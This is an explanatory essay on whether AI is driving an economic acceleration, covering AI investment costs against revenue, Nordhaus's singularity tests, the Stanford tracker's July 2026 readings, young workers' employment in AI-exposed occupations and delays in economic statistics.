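The revenue AI needs to cover its investment can be estimated roughly. Google says about 65 per cent of its technical investment goes on servers and networks, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres. If the same split applies to $730 billion of spending and the buildings last 20 years, one year's investment costs about $92 billion a year in wear and obsolescence, before electricity and interest. The generative AI industry earns nearly $200 billion a year, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite. That could cover the annual cost of one year's investment, perhaps two, but not several. If the servers are obsolete after three years, the annual cost of one year's investment rises to $171 billion. AI revenue has lately been growing much faster than capital spending, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

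No single figure separates the two explanations, but they imply different combinations:

| | Boom financed by expectations | Self-financing loop | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Grows more slowly than computing costs | Keeps pace with computing costs or outgrows them | Outgrew costs over the year, but not in Anthropic's third quarter |
| Rent on old chips | Rises while funding lasts, then falls | Holds up as new chips arrive | Up strongly by March, mixed in November |
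| Borrowing | Rises faster than revenue, often with suppliers' help | Falls relative to revenue | Cash flow shrinking, suppliers sharing risk |
| Use | Chips stand idle or run unprofitable services | Paying customers compete for capacity | Unsold servers, but expensive short-term capacity |

A heavily used AI product can still lose money if customers pay too little to cover its costs. Meta says its AI agent Muse needs a great deal of computing power, and it expects Muse to become profitable only after efficiency improves more than tenfold and revenue grows further.

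The evidence from late 2026 fits a loop that finances itself at Anthropic but depends on expectations further along the chain, where companies are building for customers they do not yet have. It does not show that AI progress would speed up with a fixed stock of chips. The closest measure of that is revenue per dollar spent on computing power, which roughly tripled at Anthropic, where revenue rose twelvefold in a year while spending on computing power was growing about fourfold. Better algorithms could explain this, but so could wider adoption or a shift of chips from research to serving customers.

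A bubble and a real acceleration can also happen together. Suppose companies build data centres for a tenfold rise in demand, and demand rises only fivefold. Half the capacity stands idle, rents collapse and lenders lose heavily, even though fivefold growth is extraordinary. Developers with cash could then rent the idle chips cheaply and run many more AI researchers, so AI research might speed up just after the crash. But raising money for new data centres would be much harder, and the economic loop could stall for years.

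## What would national statistics show, and what do they show now?

Revenue and chip rents cover a small part of the economy. Economists need national statistics to find out whether the rest is accelerating. The best-known list of what to look for comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) uses "singularity" to mean the start of rapidly rising, technology-driven growth, and proposes six tests for whether one is approaching.

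The tests come from a simple growth model in which the number of workers is constant, machines get 10 per cent better every year, and machines can replace workers fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25). Capital's share of income therefore rises, and growth speeds up because the economy can add machines but not workers. Growth takes about 70 years to speed up dramatically, and it passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 per cent.

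Nordhaus's 2017 draft applied the tests to American data:

| Sign of a singularity | Reason to expect it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour are substitutes (elasticity above one) | Otherwise scarce labour limits growth, however good machines become | Ambiguous: about one |
| Productivity growth rises | Better machines let the same workers produce more | No: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
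| The capital share rises | Machines take over work from people | Yes: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Machines multiply and improve | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Companies invest in what improves fastest | Yes, but slowly |
| Official figures miss productivity gains | Unmeasured improvements in computers would appear as TFP growth in industries that use them | No sign up to 2014 |

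Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and found that the capital share would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to become as dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near. In 2021 he kept that conclusion and added that the tests could give early warning.

He also found that, across 89 categories of spending since 1929, consumers had shifted their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest. This lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, as one would expect if weak links matter.

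The dates are the least reliable part of Nordhaus's model. Raising the capital share from 40 to 80 per cent requires a roughly 7,800-fold increase in effective capital per worker (the number of machines multiplied by their quality). At 15 per cent growth a year, that takes 64 years. If effective capital doubled every year, it would take 13 years, and the capital share would rise by more than 3 points in the first year alone. A sudden acceleration in the capital share would therefore be more informative than its level.

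In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson objected that Nordhaus's model of a singularity is far from the only possible one. One thing it omits is recursive self-improvement. Its machines get 10 per cent better every year however capable they become, so it is of little use for estimating how quickly an acceleration that began in AI research would spread.

### Three tests kept, three dropped

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned this approach into a regularly updated set of indicators, the Transformation Tracker. It kept the tests for productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also dropped unmeasured productivity gains because official accounts leave them out by definition. The lab plans to add an estimate of these gains from its own research.

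The Lab dropped the capital-to-output ratio because it is unclear whether it would rise or fall. Suppose an economy has $300 of capital and produces $100 a year. Companies build another $100 of data centres, which at first add almost nothing to output, so the ratio rises from three to about four. If AI then learns to do most work, the same $400 of capital might produce $400 a year, and the ratio would fall to one. The Lab expects the ratio to fall in the long run, as each machine produces more.

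Nordhaus expected the capital-output ratio to rise because he measured capital in efficiency units, so a computer that is twice as good counts as two computers. If it counts as one, output per machine in his model eventually grows as fast as machines improve, and the ratio falls, which matches the Lab's long-run result. The test therefore depends on how well statisticians adjust for quality, which is particularly hard to do for AI chips.

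The Lab kept the three surviving tests and added output growth, output per hour of work, the real interest rate (which should rise if people expect to be much richer), and growth in energy use and in electricity generation. It also split information capital into three measures and added two measures of supply chains, for a total of 12 series.

### How much of a price goes to capital?

The supply-chain measures are the most original part of the tracker. They estimate how much of each dollar customers spend on a product goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting every stage of production. The Lab calls this share the network-adjusted private capital share.

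For example, suppose a computer costs $1,000:

| Company | Receives | Pays suppliers | Pays workers | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer maker | $1,000 | $600 | $200 | $200 |
| Parts maker | $600 | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| Materials producer | $150 | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| Whole chain | | | $400 | $600 |

The computer maker divides its own contribution equally between workers and owners, but the capital share for the whole chain is 60 per cent. If that share reached 100 per cent, no company in the chain would be paying anyone to work, and machines would mine the materials, make the parts and assemble the computers. If the product is itself a machine, such a chain could reproduce itself, like the self-building industry described earlier.

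The Lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share. A share near 100 per cent would be hard to explain without automation, but a moderate increase could easily have other causes. If the parts maker in the example used its market power to charge $300 more, and the computer maker passed this on, the capital share would rise from 60 to 69 per cent without any new automation.

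### The readings of July 2026

To rate each series, the Lab fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, with fluctuations like those in the earlier data. The simulated paths do not continue the old trend. They fluctuate around the level that the trend had reached in 2010. Finally, the Lab compares the latest one-year average of the real series with the simulations:

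- At or below the 20th percentile, the series is contradictory evidence.
- Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, it is neutral.
- From the 80th percentile up to the 95th, it is mild evidence of a transformation.
- At the 95th percentile or above, it is strong evidence.

On 1 July 2026 the ratings were:

| Rating | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of the capital stock |
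| Mild | Real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth of electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; supply-chain capital share in electronics; highest supply-chain capital share |
| Contradictory | None |

The Lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Output and productivity were growing at about their usual rates. The supply-chain share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak earlier in the century. These shares are fairly good evidence that factories were not yet close to running without people.

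The categories can make small movements look important. The Lab classed the real interest rate as neutral in the June version of the tracker and as mild evidence by July, although it described the rate in the same words both times, as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range.

### What do the strong readings prove?

Both strong series were already rising before modern AI existed, and the Lab's method gives a high rating to any series that keeps rising. For example, a share of income that has grown by half a point a year since 1997 would be 8 points above its 2010 level in 2026. If it normally fluctuates by around 2 points, it would almost certainly count as strong evidence, even though its growth rate has not changed in 29 years.

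The Lab chose this deliberately so that the persistence of an old trend would count as evidence, and so that a falling series would not earn a high rating merely by falling more slowly. This is reasonable if decades of ordinary automation are the early part of the same process, as they are in Jones and Tonetti's model. But it means that a strong rating shows only that a trend has continued since 2010. Detecting an acceleration would require comparing the series with an extension of its old trend.

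Chance explains the high ratings less well than the old trends do. If the 12 series were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, at least two would be rated strong about 12 per cent of the time, but at least six would be rated mild or strong only 2 per cent of the time. These percentages are approximate because the series are not independent: several measure investment in software and computers.

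A rising capital share can also have causes other than automation. Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors, and large companies' market power could raise it too. The share of software and R&D in the capital stock measures what companies invest in but not their returns from it. A drug company that spends more on laboratories raises this share as much as a company that automates its accounts department.

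Renting makes information capital harder to track. If a law firm buys a server, the server counts as part of the firm's capital stock, but using the same server through a cloud service only adds to the firm's bills. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) identifies cloud delivery as one of the main reasons national accounts mismeasure AI capital. The paper proposes tracking the share of income that AI capital earns and how quickly the cost of renting it changes, but the same mismeasurement affects both figures.

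### Young workers in exposed jobs

The tracker has no employment series, but AI could affect hiring years before it affects output. A company that expects AI to do more of its work next year can stop recruiting now.

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at companies that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

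Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 10 per cent in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

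The gap comes from less hiring rather than more dismissals, and young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave them. Base pay has hardly changed. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, so none of these factors explains all of it. Education may explain more. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees shrinks the difference to 9 points, with a standard error of 5. In a second sample, the same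 adjustment shrinks the difference from 19 points to 6, with a standard error of 7.5, so the true difference there could easily be zero.

This does not settle the matter, because AI may have its effect through education. If language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, graduates without experience would be the first to suffer. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

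Another possibility is that companies are hiring less for reasons unrelated to AI. Low turnover protects people who already have jobs but makes it harder to find a first one. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that graduates' late entry into work is not the only cause. But exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

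Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused, in their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. That seems right, because the data cannot show how much of the employment gap for young workers is due to AI. AI probably explains part of it, since the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall in jobs for young workers, the effect on total employment would be small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. The missing jobs therefore equal at most about 1.2 per cent of all employment, spread over three and a half years. Employment rose by 6 per cent across the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

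The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts were also ending, as in the United States. Total employment did not differ significantly between companies that use AI intensively and other companies.

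The similarity between the two countries makes a purely American explanation less likely, but interest rates rose in both, so the French data do not rule out higher rates as an explanation. According to DG Trésor, the treasury department of France's economics ministry, studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and companies still make only modest use of AI.

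### The American labour market in late 2026

The national figures are harder to interpret. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent. This was possible because the labour force shrank by 178,000. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker thinks the previous three months' average growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is close to zero.

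*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes one analyst who thought the November jobs report showed an extremely strong labour market, since almost everyone who wanted a job already had one. Other analysts were alarmed by the same report. AI investment was also creating some jobs, for example in manufacturing, which added 13,000.

Labour force participation may be a better figure to watch than unemployment, because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress mainly to push people out of the labour force. In November 2026, 61.8 per cent of adults were working or looking for work. For that share to reach the 59.3 per cent the economists forecast for 2030 under rapid progress, it would have to fall by about 0.7 points a year, which is fast enough to notice within two or three years. The labour force shrank by a million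 over the past year, but low immigration and retirement can explain a decline of that size.

The wage data are no clearer. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell. Weaker demand for workers could explain the fall, but so could an unexpected rise in inflation.

Productivity figures for a single industry may be more useful than national figures, which would barely show a change in one small industry. If software is 2 per cent of the economy and output per programmer rises by 20 per cent, national productivity rises by only 0.4 per cent. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in the United States and France, while the industry's output has kept growing. This is what one would expect to see first if AI were replacing programmers.

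### Why the figures arrive late

Some of the delay is administrative. The United States publishes employment figures about a week after the month ends and a first estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends. Detailed figures on the capital stock and on what industries buy from each other come out once a year, usually many months after the year they cover.

First estimates can also be wrong. The November report removed 78,000 jobs from the previous figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Together with Baker's average, this implies that the earlier figures showed about 225,000 new jobs in those two months and that the revision removed a third of them. Revisions can also erase an apparent change in growth of half a percentage point.

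Adopting AI takes longer than publishing statistics. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that two-thirds of French companies with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31 per cent of those users, or about one in five of all the companies, had seen any gain in productivity. The companies expected larger gains over the next three years. This matches earlier experience in America. *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2020) found that a company's investment in digital capital, such as new skills and ways of working, predicted its productivity about three years later.

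During those years, measured productivity can even fall. Suppose a company has 100 workers, each producing $1,000 of goods a week, and assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI. Output falls to $90,000 a week, and because statisticians do not count the reorganisation as output, measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. When the reorganisation is complete, all 100 workers return to production and make $110,000 of goods a week. Measured productivity jumps by 22 per cent, although the real improvement is 10 per cent. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because the dip and recovery look like a J on a chart.

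*The Productivity J-Curve* estimates how much this matters for software, computer hardware and R&D. With the hidden investment included, American TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated annual growth by about 0.3 points over that period. The paper found small but growing effects for AI, though it predates the generative AI boom.

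The J-curve could hide the start of an acceleration, but not an explosion that went on for long. If true output grew by 10 per cent a year and measured output by only 2 per cent, hidden investment would have to make up 7 per cent of true output after one year, 20 per cent after three and 31 per cent after five. Companies could not devote nearly a third of their effort to reorganisation without anyone noticing.

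### If an acceleration began today

Ordinary fluctuations in growth delay detection further. Suppose growth averages 2 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that the 95th percentile is about 4.5 per cent. If AI adds a quarter of a point in the first year and its contribution doubles every year, growth does not pass that level until the fifth year.

The table combines these delays for an acceleration in AI research that begins in December 2026. It assumes that much better AI systems reach other companies within a year and that those companies need about three years to get most of the benefit. The times are rough guesses, but their order is more reliable.

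| Series | Delay in publication | What else delays a clear signal | Clear signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | None | Investors have to expect faster growth; deficits also move it | Months, or never |
| Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | 1–2 months | A general hiring slump looks similar | 1–2 years |
| Information capital in the capital stock | Up to 2 years | An investment boom looks the same | 2–3 years |
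| Unemployment and labour force | 1 week | Immigration, retirement and recessions | 2–4 years |
| Capital share of income | 2–3 months | It was already rising, and profits fluctuate | 2–4 years |
| Electricity generation | About 2 months | Power stations take years to build | 2–5 years |
| Output and output per hour | 1–2 months, then revisions | Slow adoption, the J-curve and fluctuations | 4–6 years |
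| TFP | Several months, then revisions | The same, plus errors in measuring capital | 4–7 years |
| Supply-chain capital share in electronics | Up to 2 years | Robots have to replace workers at every stage | 6 years or more |

Nordhaus expected the warning signs to leave people time to prepare, which in his model would be decades. But if AI capabilities doubled every six months, they would grow about a thousandfold in the five years before output figures gave a clear signal. Output and productivity were growing normally in the July 2026 readings. This is therefore good evidence that no explosion began before about 2021, but almost no evidence about whether one began in 2026.
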